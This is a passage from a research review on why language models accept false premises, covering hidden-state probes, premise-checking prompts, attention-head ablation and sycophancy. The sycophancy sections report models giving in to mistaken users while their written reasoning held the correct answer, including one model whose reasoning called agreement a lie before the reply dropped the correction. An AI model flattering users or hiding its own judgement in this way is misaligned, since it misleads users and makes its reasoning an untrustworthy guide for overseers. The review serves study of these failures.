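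Wagner drew 500 false-premise questions and 500 sound ones from CREPE's test set and gave them to Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B, and the 3B, 7B and 14B versions of Qwen2.5. The table gives the range of AUROC across these five models. AUROC is the chance that a method gives a random false-premise question a higher score than a random sound one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1.

| Signal | AUROC |
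|---|---|
| The model's confidence in its answer | 0.49–0.58 |
| Asking the model whether it can answer correctly | 0.54–0.66 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.54–0.58 |
| Asking the model whether the premise is false | 0.43–0.67 |
| Word counts, with no language model | 0.59 |
| Trained probe on hidden states | 0.69–0.73 |
| Difference-of-means direction in hidden states | 0.74–0.78 |

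Confidence here is the average log probability of the words in a short answer. It scored near chance because the models were about as confident answering false-premise questions as sound ones. Asking directly about the premise helped four of the models, but Qwen2.5 3B labeled nearly every question sound and scored below chance.

Both hidden-state methods use the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. The simpler one, difference of means, averages the hidden states of the false-premise questions, subtracts the average for the sound ones, and rescales the result to length 1 to get a direction v. A new question with hidden state h gets the score h·v. Suppose the two averages are (1.2, 0.4) and (0.8, 0.1). Their difference is (0.4, 0.3), so v = (0.8, 0.6). The averages score 1.20 and 0.70, so a natural threshold is 0.95, halfway between them. A question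 with h = (1.5, 0.5) scores 1.5 and is classified as a false-premise question.

This method did better than the trained probe on all five models. A likely reason is that a hidden state has thousands of entries and the probe had only a few hundred training questions, so the probe could easily fit accidental patterns.

An AUROC of 0.7 is too low for many uses. Wagner set a threshold meant to guarantee that a system would answer at most 15% of false-premise questions. In the final test, on the four models where this guarantee was possible, the system answered only 9–25% of the questions without false premises.

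### Why the same method looks nearly perfect on SelfAware

Wagner's hidden-state probes scored 0.97–0.99 on another data set, SelfAware. It mixes ordinary factual questions with questions that have no definite answer, for example because scientists disagree, the answer is a matter of taste, or the question is philosophical. The two groups come from different sources and use different vocabulary, so a single word like "consciousness" may be enough for a probe to tell which group a question belongs to.

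A classifier using only word counts scored 0.87 on SelfAware, which is 0.37 above chance. The hidden-state probe scored about 0.48 above chance, so word choice could account for roughly three-quarters of its success. This estimate is rough because the two classifiers may rely on different cues. CREPE is a fairer test because both groups of questions come from the same forum and similar dates, and the word-count classifier scored only 0.59 there.

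Some of what the SelfAware probe learned goes beyond vocabulary. Wagner tested the Gemma probe on factual questions about real and made-up countries, which share neither topic nor style with SelfAware's philosophical questions. The probe scored 0.76 on these questions, and a probe trained on them scored 0.64 on SelfAware. Models have separate internal features for unfamiliar names, so the country result may partly reflect how they process those names.

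The SelfAware probes also worked on CREPE, scoring 0.65–0.70. So the two data sets share a signal, but it is much weaker than the SelfAware scores suggest.

Even on CREPE, word counts are a weak control. A word-count classifier trained on a few hundred questions can't learn that "Moon" and "only at night" don't belong together, but a general-purpose text encoder might. The trained probe's score also barely changed between models with 2 and 14 billion parameters, as it would if the probe relied mainly on properties of the question that any competent model encodes.

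### Telling a model to check premises

Wagner tested whether, if models can partly detect false premises, it is enough to tell them to look for false premises. The test used Llama 3.1 8B, with 120 false-premise and 120 sound questions held out from the probe's training. One prompt contained only an instruction to answer. The other also included an instruction to briefly point out what was wrong, instead of answering, if the question contained a false assumption.

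With the plain prompt, Llama never explicitly challenged a false premise. With the added instruction, it challenged 74% of them, but it also challenged 57% of the sound questions. One of its responses was that "Neosporin is not an antibiotic", although it is an antibiotic ointment. Qwen2.5 7B did worse, challenging 76% of false premises and 78% of sound questions.

The zero for the plain prompt overstates how readily the models accept false assumptions. That prompt asked for an answer "in a few words", and replies were cut off after 24 tokens, which leaves little room for a correction. Replies to the other prompt could run to 48 tokens. The scoring also counted only replies that denied the premise in an explicit, recognisable form.

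Wagner then used the hidden-state probe to decide which questions should get the checking prompt, which contained the added instruction. At the probe's threshold, 35% of questions got this prompt and the rest got the plain one. As a control, Wagner gave the checking prompt to the same share of questions, chosen at random.

| Policy | Llama: false premises challenged | Llama: sound questions challenged | Qwen 7B: false premises challenged | Qwen 7B: sound questions challenged |
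|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always check | 74% | 57% | 76% | 78% |
| Check at random | 26% | 20% | 27% | 27% |
| Check when the probe flags the question | 42% | 14% | 41% | 16% |

The probe made the models more selective, but less than Wagner's summary suggests in describing precision as roughly tripling. Precision is the share of challenges aimed at questions with a false premise. With equal numbers of false-premise and sound questions, the rates in the table give Llama a precision of 74/(74 + 57), or 56%, without the probe and 42/(42 + 14), or 75%, with it. The number of correct challenges for every wrong one rises from 1.3 to 3.

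A challenge also has to give the right correction. Wagner used an inference model to check Llama's challenges against CREPE's reference corrections, and it confirmed only 53% of the challenges. Some of the rest were confident but wrong, and others were probably good corrections that the inference model missed.

### A realistic mix of questions

Precision also depends on how common false premises are. If a fraction π of questions have a false premise, and a policy challenges a fraction t of those and a fraction f of sound questions, then

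precision = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f).

*Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (Wang, Shwartz and Gonen, 2026) estimated π by labelling 100 questions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. About 13% had a false presupposition. Because the sample is small, the true figure could plausibly be between 8% and 21%. It may be higher in fields such as medicine, where people often lack background knowledge.

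At 13%, 1,000 questions would include 130 with a false premise and 870 sound ones. Llama's rates then give these results:

| Policy | Correct challenges | Wrong challenges | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always check | 96 | 496 | 16% |
| Check at random | 34 | 174 | 16% |
| Check when the probe flags the question | 55 | 122 | 31% |

Even with the probe, more than two-thirds of the challenges would be wrong. If about half of the correct challenges included the right correction, only around 29 of the 130 mistaken users would learn what their mistake was.

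Using the probe is better than never checking if the benefit of catching one false premise is at least as great as the harm of 122/55, or about 2.2, wrong challenges. Checking every question instead would add 41 correct challenges and 374 wrong ones, about nine wrong for each correct one. That might be acceptable for questions about drug doses, but it would make a general-purpose chatbot very annoying to use.

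Wang and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they tested several methods for catching false presuppositions on four benchmarks, including CREPE. Methods that did better on false-premise questions tended to do worse on sound ones. When they weighted the scores to match the 13% estimate, simply asking the model to answer scored best overall.

Improvements are hard to achieve because sound questions carry most of the weight in the overall score. If V_F is a method's average score, from 1 to 5, on false-premise questions and V_T is its average on sound ones, the overall score is 0.13V_F + 0.87V_T. A method that gains 3 points on false-premise questions improves the overall score only if it loses less than 0.13 × 3/0.87, or about 0.45 points, on sound ones. Every point counts equally within this weighting, so the formula would undervalue checking if going along with a false premise did more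 harm than wrongly disputing a true one.

Wang and colleagues traced much of the problem to fact-checking. They gave models presuppositions that people had extracted from the questions and asked whether each was true. On questions about cancer, Gemini 3 Flash rejected 93% of the false presuppositions but accepted only 33% of the true ones. When it reasoned before answering, it accepted 22% of the true ones. On simpler facts from a database, it accepted 74% without outside documents and 76% with web search. Without documents, Llama 3 8B accepted only 22% of the true presuppositions about cancer and 23% of those from the database.

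These results seem to conflict with Wagner's, where models asked about a premise usually called it sound. In Wagner's study, the average probability Qwen2.5 7B gave to a question having no false premise was 0.93 for sound questions and 0.84 for false-premise questions. In Wang and colleagues' cancer test, the same model accepted only 16% of true presuppositions. The two studies used different questions and also worded the request differently. The wording may lead a model to accept or reject nearly everything without making it better at telling true premises from false ones.

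### Earlier work on unanswerable questions

Research on this kind of signal began with questions that a given passage doesn't answer. *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability* (Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) tested whether three models declined to answer a question when the accompanying passage lacked the information. The measure was F1, which combines precision with the share of unanswerable questions caught. On one set of Google queries, the 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5 scored 5.7%, but 85.6% when the prompt mentioned that the question might be unanswerable.

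The hint had a downside here too, lowering the models' average score on answerable questions by about 8 points. But it worked far better than Wagner's instruction did on CREPE, probably because the passage contained everything needed to check the question. To check a premise in one of CREPE's Reddit questions, a model has to rely on what it learned in training.

Even without the hint, Slobodkin and colleagues could predict from the hidden state of the first generated token whether a question was answerable. Their linear classifier needed only 800 training examples, and it also worked on questions from other data sets.

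But a question can be unanswerable without presupposing anything false. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (Lavi, Milo and Geva, 2025) gives the example "What architecture type came after Early Gothic?", paired with a passage that ends at Early Gothic. The question is sound, but the passage doesn't contain the answer.

Lavi and colleagues used the difference-of-means method on four data sets of this kind, with Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. They then applied the resulting directions to SelfAware and CREPE without recomputing them. When they adjusted the threshold for each data set, F1 was 71–79% on SelfAware but only 59–62% on CREPE, and the CREPE scores were 36–46% without that adjustment. So a direction for detecting that a passage doesn't answer a question also helps detect questions with no definite answer, but it detects false presuppositions only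 weakly.

Changing the hidden states along these directions strongly affected the models' answers, unlike removing the truth probe's direction in Minerva. When Lavi and colleagues added the direction at full strength, the models declined to answer 96.8% of unanswerable questions and 95.2% of answerable ones. When they subtracted it, these rates fell to 19.4% and 2.0%.

This shows that the direction can control whether a model declines, but not that it represents the question as unanswerable. Lavi and colleagues chose each direction from many candidates because adding it made the word "unanswerable" more likely, so we would expect a strong effect on declining even if the direction only triggered that word.

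An experiment on much smaller models supports the second interpretation. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) used questions that models either declined or answered with made-up facts. On Qwen3 1.7B, pushing the hidden state along a refusal direction made most of the made-up answers begin like refusals. Only about a third of those replies were actual refusals, and the rest went on to give an answer. Forcing the model to start with the same words, without changing its hidden state, produced the same rate of actual refusals. The direction therefore seems to affect how a reply opens more than the information the model has.

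### Predicting when a model will give in

Wagner's probe estimates whether a question has a false premise. In *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) used a related method to predict, from the first 5–10% of a response, whether a model would endorse a false claim. In the conversations they studied, a user asks a question containing a subtly false claim and then pushes back four times, more strongly each time.

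They trained a small network to compress the hidden states up to each point into 128 numbers from which it could predict the next 128. A simple classifier then took those numbers as input. On Qwen3.5 35B, this method worked better than conventional probes, but only when the training also included labels for whether the model accepted the false assumption. Without those labels, the predictions were above chance but weaker.

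This approach could help a monitor stop a response early, but it addresses a different question from Wagner's. A model may endorse a false claim because it missed the error or because it yielded to pressure, and both cases get the same label. The opening words of a response, such as "You're right", can also suggest that the model will endorse the claim. The main comparison includes only methods that read hidden states, so it does not show how well a classifier could have predicted the label from the text alone.

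### Do hidden states contain more than the output?

Wagner's results seem to support the popular claim that language models contain more knowledge than their answers show. In *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026), Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues make this claim about multiple-choice questions. They computed a direction from 50 examples by comparing the hidden states for right and wrong answers, then picked the answer that scored highest along it. On a set of science questions, this raised Gemma 2 2B's accuracy from 44.4% to 66.5%. For judging single answers, the direction had an AUROC of 0.693, compared with 0.578 for the probability the model assigned to the answer's words.

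That probability may be a poor measure of what the model can express, because it also depends on how common the wording is and is split among different ways of saying the same thing. Models often do better when they see all the options and pick a letter. A direction would need to outperform the best output format to show that the hidden states contain something the output lacks.

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They asked Qwen3 0.6B whether 1,200 conclusions followed from given premises. Half did, but the model answered "yes" every time. A probe on its hidden states still separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96.

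The model's output still contained this information, however. Villuri and colleagues subtracted the model's score for "no" from its score for "yes" and found that this margin separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.89. The margin was usually higher for valid conclusions, but it was above zero for both kinds. For example, suppose two invalid conclusions have margins of 3 and 4, and two valid ones have margins of 5 and 6. The model says "yes" to all four because every margin is positive, but a threshold of 4.5 would separate them perfectly. Raising the threshold increased the real model's accuracy to 81%. In the 8B version of the model, the probe outperformed the margin by less than 0.01.

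*Knowing Without Naming* (2026) makes a similar distinction "between what is computed and what is said". It counts a model's hidden states and the probability the model assigns to the word "yes" as computed, and the confidence rating the model writes out as said.

A misplaced threshold could help explain why the models in Wagner's study challenged either no questions or most of them, including sound ones, depending on the prompt. It can't explain the gap in AUROC, which is computed from the order of the scores without a threshold. Wagner's premise check already used the kind of measure Villuri and colleagues recommend, the probability of "no", and still scored below the hidden-state methods.

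Training explains much of the remaining gap. The probe was trained on several hundred labelled CREPE questions, while the premise check had no examples. The probe trained on SelfAware is a fairer comparison because it didn't use CREPE's labels either.

| Model | Premise check | Probe trained on SelfAware | Probe trained on CREPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
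| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

For every model except Qwen2.5 3B, the SelfAware probe and the premise check differ by at most 0.03, which is within the margin of error for a test of about 500 questions. The hidden states clearly contain information that a classifier can learn to use. But for those four models, there is little sign that the hidden states already contain a judgement about the premise that is missing from the model's answer to a direct question. The comparison would be fairer still if the premise check also used the probe's labelled examples, either in the prompt or to train a small classifier on its outputs.

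It is also unclear whether such probes measure anything particular to the model. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues trained classifiers to predict whether a model would answer correctly. On standard tests, classifiers that read another model's hidden states did about as well as those that read the model's own. Kazei tested Qwen3 1.7B on their own set of questions and found that its hidden states improved predictions of correctness by at most about 3 percentage points over features of the question. On two standard sets of factual questions, Llama 3.2 3B's hidden states improved predictions by 21–25 points, 5.7 times Qwen's gain on one set and 2.2 times on the other. The answer therefore probably varies between models and data sets.

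The false assumptions that matter most may also be the hardest to detect. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge, not whether the result is true. For one class of false answers, the hidden states largely overlapped with those for correct answers. If the same is true of premises, a probe would tend to miss popular misconceptions, which a model has read many times, and catch stranger errors that users make less often.

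### What the probe reads

Wagner's probe responds to something wrong with the question as a whole. It does not predict whether the model will answer correctly. On SelfAware, Gemma's average probe score was 0.90 for questions it answered correctly and 0.86 for answerable questions it got wrong, but −0.90 for unanswerable ones. The signal is also not specific to false presuppositions. A probe trained on SelfAware also works on CREPE, yet a question can lack a definite answer without taking anything false for granted, for example because it is about a matter of taste.

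The probe also gives only one score per question. The question "Why did Einstein win the Nobel Prize for relativity before he moved to America?" presupposes that he won it for relativity, which is false, and that he moved to America, which is true. A high score would not show which assumption is false.

A probe could not learn to recognise presupposed content from CREPE's labels, because questions without false assumptions have presuppositions too. "Why is the sky blue?" presupposes that the sky is blue, just as "Why does the Moon only come out at night?" presupposes that the Moon only comes out at night. The two groups of questions differ in whether their presuppositions are true.

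A researcher could test whether the probe is sensitive to presupposition by giving it the kind of prompt pair that would help with Minerva. One prompt asserts an error, the other presupposes it, and both end with the same question. A probe that detects only the error would give both prompts a high score.

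## Why models accept premises they could correct

Leading commercial models now correct most false premises in their first reply, but they often abandon the correction if the user insists. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on 100 false-presupposition questions from CREPE. A second language model played a mistaken user and argued back, in conversations of up to 25 turns.

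| | No correction in first reply | Failed by turn 5 | Failed by turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2% | 25% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3% | 42% | 74% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8% | 50% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 51% | 97% |

The last two columns include the failures in the first. After the first reply, a model failed only if it stated the false premise as a general truth in its own voice. The first column may understate how often the models fail, because CREPE has been public for years and they may have seen its corrections in training. The instruction-tuned Olmo 3 7B, a much smaller model, left out the correction in 37% of its first replies.

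How often models push back also depends on what the user asks for. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) covers seven models, including GPT-5.5, in five languages. When a user quoted a false statement and asked for search terms or papers related to it, only 65.3% of replies contained any pushback, even hedged. Sathyanathan and colleagues found a larger effect in GPT-OSS 20B. With a medium amount of reasoning, its accuracy on false claims fell from 78.8% for neutral questions to 29.6% at the strongest level of presupposition.

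Small models vary widely in how often they confidently answer questions with false premises. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (Pandey, Pandey and Raghu, 2026) tested the model of about 3 billion parameters that Apple offers to app developers. Apple's model answered 69.1% of 110 such questions with a self-assigned confidence of at least 80 out of 100, compared with 7.3–26.4% for three models of similar size. It nearly always rated its confidence at about 99, which may explain part of the gap.

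Older scores are a poor guide to current models. *MultiHoax* (Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi, 2025) reports that newer models easily handle the kinds of questions found in early test sets, such as what colour human wings usually are.

### Attention heads that respond to the false detail

*Whispers that Shake Foundations* (Yuan, Cao and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed internal explanation. The researchers studied the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 Chat, using only facts from a public database that the model stated correctly when asked, such as Einstein's 1921 Nobel Prize in Physics. They then changed one detail of each fact and built a question around the false version, such as why Einstein received the 1920 prize. On questions that gave a film the wrong release year, the larger model's accuracy was only 24.3%.

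Yuan and colleagues looked for the cause in the model's attention heads. These are components in each layer that move information from earlier tokens to the current one. To measure a head's effect, they followed the question with a fill-in-the-blank sentence asking for the true fact, and ran the model three times:

1. In the clean run, the model reads the original question, with "1920". The researchers store every head's output and record the score P of the true answer.
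2. In the masked run, a placeholder such as "XX" replaces "1920", and the researchers store every head's output again.
3. In the last run, the model reads the original question, but one head gets its output from the masked run. All the other heads stay frozen at their outputs from the clean run. The true answer now has the score P′.

The head's influence is

E = P′ − P.

Suppose "1921" scores 8.0 in the clean run and 8.6 in the last one. The influence is 0.6, meaning this head's response to "1920" had lowered the correct answer's score by that much. The other heads are frozen and can't react to the change, so the method misses heads that do harm only in combination or by passing false information to later heads.

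A few heads, which Yuan and colleagues call false premise heads, had much more influence than the rest. In the 7-billion-parameter model, they were mostly in the first half of the layers. The researchers examined two of them closely and found that they attended mainly to nearby tokens. Yuan and colleagues conclude that such heads process the false detail without connecting it to the subject, in this case Einstein.

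Their method for reducing the errors, FAITH, sets the output of these heads to zero at the tokens of the false detail while the model answers.

| | Heads constrained | Accuracy before | Accuracy with FAITH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, prizes | 5 | 14.4% | 38.6% |
| Llama 2 7B, films | 5 | 46.5% | 77.7% |
| Llama 2 13B, prizes | 20 | 4.8% | 24.3% |
| Llama 2 13B, films | 15 | 24.3% | 59.0% |

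Yuan and colleagues summarise this as a gain of nearly 20 points from constraining about 1% of the heads. That matches the smallest of the four gains, 19.6 points with 1.25% of the heads. The largest was 34.7 points. Constraining randomly chosen heads didn't help. In the smaller model, heads found with the prize questions worked about as well on the film questions as heads found with the film questions. In the larger model, accuracy on the film questions using heads found with the prize questions ranged from 38% to 63%, depending on which prize questions the researchers used.

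These heads clearly affect the answers, but FAITH may not make the model detect the mistake. An answer counted as correct if it contained the true detail. Zeroing the heads' output at "1920" reduces how much information about that year reaches the rest of the model, which may then produce "1921" from its training while explaining the prize. The user would see the right year but no correction. FAITH also requires someone to identify the false words first, so it can't be applied to a question nobody has checked. Yuan and colleagues report no results for questions with correct dates, where the same heads may carry useful information. This is a serious gap because Wang and colleagues found that methods that catch more false premises tend to do worse on sound questions.

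The results also varied with the wording. Two of the film questions asked what a film was about while giving the wrong release year. One said the film was "released in" that year, and the other put the year directly before the word "film". Llama 2 13B gave the true year for 42.1% of the first kind and only 2.3% of the second, although the year was background information in both. The word "released" may have prompted it to mention the release date. The 7-billion-parameter model gave the true year about 41% of the time for both kinds.

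Nobody appears to have replicated the finding in newer models as of December 2026.

### Enough information to answer

The heads show where a false detail enters the computation, but not why the model fails to check it. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (Madiraju, 2026) proposes that models check whether they have enough information to answer, not whether the information is well founded.

Each test item was a school-level maths problem followed by a question with an invented premise. In one problem, Jones has 14 items and the text gives no price. When the premise was that Jones was born in Ohio and the model had to give the total in dollars, it replied that it couldn't tell because the problem contained no financial information. When the premise was that Jones sells each item for $3, the model multiplied 14 by 3 and answered $42. The text supports neither premise, but only the second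 can be used to calculate a total.

Madiraju wrote 150 items for each condition and tested four models. These are the results when the premise was about a person named in the problem:

| | Says unanswerable: irrelevant premise | Says unanswerable: usable premise | Gives an answer: irrelevant premise | Gives an answer: usable premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 85.3% | 55.3% | 36.7% | 54.7% |
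| Qwen2.5 3B | 67.3% | 47.3% | 46.7% | 75.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.7% | 74.0% | 18.7% | 40.0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 90.7% | 78.7% | 23.3% | 48.7% |

Some replies did both, so the two rates can add up to more than 100%. The pattern was the same when the premise concerned someone the problem didn't mention. Madiraju scored the models' replies by matching phrases and did not analyze hidden states.

The contrast is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model only reported that a price was missing and did not reject the claim that Jones was born in Ohio. A model that accepted every premise would also call every question with an irrelevant premise unanswerable, and it would answer every question with a usable one. The models tested, however, still called 47–79% of the questions with usable premises unanswerable. Madiraju also acknowledges that computing $42 is reasonable if "given that" invites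 the reader to suppose the premise, and cites Lewis on accommodation. Nothing in the problem contradicts the $3 price either, so the model isn't ignoring information it has.

Another of Madiraju's experiments supports the explanation better, although it tested only Gemma 4 E2B. It used worked solutions in which one intermediate number was missing or wrong. When a number late in the solution was missing, the model still reached the right answer 97.9% of the time. When that number was wrong, the model did so only 34.5% of the time, even though it could have checked the number against the problem. Across all positions, the model flagged the error only 34% of the time.

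The explanation failed when models judged solutions instead of producing them. Madiraju expected the judges to flag invented facts less often than missing steps, but the largest model flagged 29.3% of solutions with an invented fact and 4.7% of those with a missing step.

A model may also detect a problem and fail to act on it. Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, tested this with impossible maths and code, such as computing cot(−540°), which is undefined. Before the models began to reply, a single direction in their hidden states separated possible from impossible prompts, with an average AUROC of 0.94 across 11 models. The models often answered the impossible prompts anyway. This direction was nearly perpendicular to the one that makes models refuse harmful requests (average cosine 0.09). Du and Hu conclude that models recognise impossibility but don't connect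 it to refusal.

There is little reason to expect "this sum has no answer" and "this request is harmful" to share a direction, so the low cosine between them doesn't show where the connection fails. Adding the impossibility direction made Mistral 7B treat some solvable problems as invalid, which is more informative because it shows that the signal can affect replies, at least when a researcher strengthens it. But Du and Hu did not intervene on questions with false factual premises. On real questions of that kind, the internal signal Wagner measured was much weaker, so those models may have had a weaker basis for correcting the premise.

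### Going along with the user

Another possible explanation is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong. Developers train most chatbots to give replies that people rate highly. If people prefer replies that agree with them, models learn to agree. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) discusses earlier research that found some forms of sycophancy grow stronger after this training.

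Tang and colleagues recorded long conversations in which models sometimes gave in while their reasoning still contained the right answer. At the turn where the model gave in, its written reasoning contained the correct position in 83% of the cases examined for Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and in 50% for Claude Sonnet 5. In one case, DeepSeek's reasoning described agreement as a lie and included a plan to add a correction, but the reply left the correction out.

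Models also weakened their position after 44.3% of the simulated user's emotional appeals, compared with 20.0% of its fallacious appeals to logic. This fits the idea that models respond to social pressure as well as evidence. But the simulated user chose its tactics during the conversation, and may have turned to emotional appeals when the model's position was already becoming less firm.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that the desire to please explains less of this behavior than people assume. They gave two GPT-5.6 models and two Claude 5 models multiple-choice questions together with a claim that a particular wrong answer was right. The models were more likely to adopt the wrong answer when the claim came from an apparently credible source than when it came from the user. It made little difference whether the prompt said the user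 or only an independent grader would see the answer. A model that agreed only to win the user's approval should have agreed less when only the grader would see its answer. This doesn't rule out the training explanation, though, because a habit of agreeing learned in training could persist even when the user won't see the answer.

Shapira and colleagues then looked inside Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B for weights that support sycophancy. For a weight w, they estimated how much setting it to zero would increase the loss ℓ on sycophantic replies, which measures how unlikely the model finds them:

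change in loss ≈ −w · ∂ℓ/∂w.

If w is 0.5 and the derivative is −0.2, the estimate is +0.1, so removing the weight should make the sycophantic reply less likely. The researchers set aside weights that mattered for ordinary answers, then removed the 1,000 remaining weights with the highest estimates. Sycophancy fell, but the models also became less willing to accept corrections from reliable sources. When the researchers repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the chosen weights were the same. By comparison, repeating the original selection with new examples gave an overlap of 70–85%, so the two behaviours seem to depend only partly on the same weights.

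The prompts in these experiments state the claims outright, as in "I believe the answer is B." The results therefore explain why a model might accept a falsehood from a user, but they don't show whether the model is more likely to accept it when the user presupposes it.

### What the explanations predict

The explanations make different predictions if the user asserts the same falsehood instead of presupposing it, and then asks the same question.

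| Cause of acceptance | Effect of asserting the falsehood instead |
|---|---|
| False premise heads | little change, because the false detail is the same |
| Checking only for sufficient information | no change, because the same information is available |
| Deference to the user | no change or more acceptance, because the user's belief is at least as clear |
| A marker of "taken for granted" | less acceptance, because the falsehood is now open to dispute |

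The explanation in the last row matters most for whether models distinguish asserted from presupposed content. It is close to accommodation in human conversation. *Accommodation and Epistemic Vigilance* (Cheng, Hawkins and Jurafsky, 2026) applies that idea to models' failure to challenge harmful beliefs. The prediction for deference is the least certain. Contradicting an assertion takes only a "No", while disputing a presupposition interrupts the conversation, so a model trained to be agreeable might challenge presuppositions less often than assertions.

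Davide and Collovà found that Minerva accepted far more falsehoods when the prompt presupposed them. That seems to support the last row, but most of those prompts also changed the subject. *Pushback in a Haystack* suggests that changing the task alone can matter. Most of the models it tested corrected the same false statements less often when the user asked for reading material about them than when the user asked whether they were true.

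The Minerva results also limit the sufficiency explanation. When a prompt asserted that London is the capital of France and then asked for the capital, the model could have answered "London" from the prompt alone, but it usually answered "Paris". The sufficiency explanation may explain more when the model has no knowledge that conflicts with the premise, as in Madiraju's maths problems.

Neither Yuan and colleagues nor Madiraju compared asserting a falsehood with presupposing the same falsehood. All eight of Yuan and colleagues' question templates presuppose the false detail, and the masked run removes the detail without changing how the question presents it. Madiraju's comparison labelled "assertion" contrasts asking how many settlements the Normans controlled with supplying the number in a "given that" clause. A plain "No" would not deny that clause, so the clause is not an assertion in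 the sense used here. Neither study therefore shows that a marker of "taken for granted" causes models to accept false premises.

### A patching experiment

To test for such a marker, a researcher could use pairs like these:

- "Einstein won the 1920 Nobel Prize in Physics. Where was he born?"
- "Few people know that Einstein won the 1920 Nobel Prize in Physics. Where was he born?"

As in the pair proposed for Minerva, only the second prompt presupposes the error. If a model corrects the year less often on the second prompt, the researcher can copy that run's hidden states for the words "Einstein" through "Physics" into the first run and measure how far the correction rate falls.

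The copied states would contain more than a possible marker, so the experiment needs controls. One is to copy states from "I can tell you that Einstein won the 1920 Nobel Prize in Physics", which puts the same words in an embedded clause but still makes them the main point. This should have little effect. Another is to ask the model directly, after the patch, which year's prize Einstein won. If it now answers 1920 more often, the patch has changed what it treats as true, not just whether it disputes the premise. The effect should also carry over to other triggers. As with "knows" and "thinks", the researcher should patch the last token of the question too.

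Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, offer a way to make the patch more selective. They kept a false claim fixed and changed only whether the prompt attributed it to a verified expert source or to the user. They averaged the hidden states for each kind of prompt and subtracted the average for neutral prompts, which gave a source shift s and a user shift u. Then they removed what the two have in common:

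m = (s + u)/2, d = (s − u) − [(s − u)·m / (m·m)] m.

For example, if s = (3, 1) and u = (1, 1), then m = (2, 1) and s − u = (2, 0). Subtracting the part of (2, 0) along m, which is (1.6, 0.8), leaves d = (0.4, −0.8). With the prompt unchanged, moving the hidden states along d, from source towards user, removed 55–61% of the gap in how strongly three models favoured the wrong answer.

The same calculation would work with presupposed and asserted sentences in place of the two speakers. The researcher should compute d from true sentences only, so that it can't simply encode falsehood, and then test it on false ones. If moving presupposed falsehoods towards "asserted" made the model correct them more often, and moving asserted falsehoods the other way made it correct them less often, that would be good evidence that a claim's presupposed status affects whether the model accepts it.

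The experiment could also test Yuan and colleagues' explanation by copying only the outputs of the false premise heads. If that closed most of the gap, the heads would be responding to how the sentence presents the year as well as to the year itself.

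## What sparse features show and do not show

Researchers must find a marker for presupposed content before they can patch or ablate it. A sparse autoencoder can help with the search because it learns thousands of candidate directions from a model's hidden states without labels. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a study of such directions devoted to presupposition or factive verbs. The closest results come from a catalogue of linguistic features and from features that respond to unfamiliar names.

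### From a hidden state to a few features

A researcher trains a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on hidden states from a finished model, which stays unchanged. The SAE's encoder turns a hidden state h into a much longer list of numbers z, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder tries to rebuild h from that list:

z = ReLU(Wₑh + bₑ)

ĥ = W_d z + b_d.

The W's are matrices of learned weights, the b's are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of z is the activation of one feature, and each column of W_d is that feature's direction. The rebuilt hidden state ĥ is the sum of the active features' directions, each weighted by its activation, plus an offset. A common SAE for Gemma 2 2B has 16,384 features for hidden states with 2,304 entries.

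Training minimises a loss with two parts:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (number of active features).

The first part measures how badly the SAE reconstructs h, and the second adds a penalty of λ for each active feature. Some SAEs instead penalise the sum of the activations or keep only the largest few.

Suppose h is (1.6, 1.2) and the available directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6). The SAE can rebuild h exactly from the first two directions, with activations of 1.6 and 1.2, or from the third alone, with an activation of 2. If λ is 0.1, the loss is 0.2 with two features and 0.1 with one, so training favours the single feature.

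Training produces features without names. To name one, a researcher can look for what the passages that activate it most strongly have in common, or compare its activation on two sets of sentences. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) lists intervention as another way to interpret a feature. To switch a feature off, the researcher subtracts its activation times its direction from the hidden state, and to switch it on, adds a multiple of that direction. If the name is right, the model's output should change accordingly.

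### A catalogue of linguistic features

Jing, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *LinguaLens*, searched Llama 3.1 8B for features matching 145 linguistic phenomena, 99 in English and 46 in Chinese. For each phenomenon, they collected 50 sentences that contained it and 50 minimally edited versions that did not. They selected features that tended to be active on the original sentences and inactive on the edited ones.

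The English list includes factives, cleft sentences, appositives and "given" information (what speaker and listener already share). Features for factives were among the ten most prominent kinds in layers 0–2, along with features for past tense and word endings. A model has done little to combine words by those layers, so the factive features may just recognise verbs such as "know".

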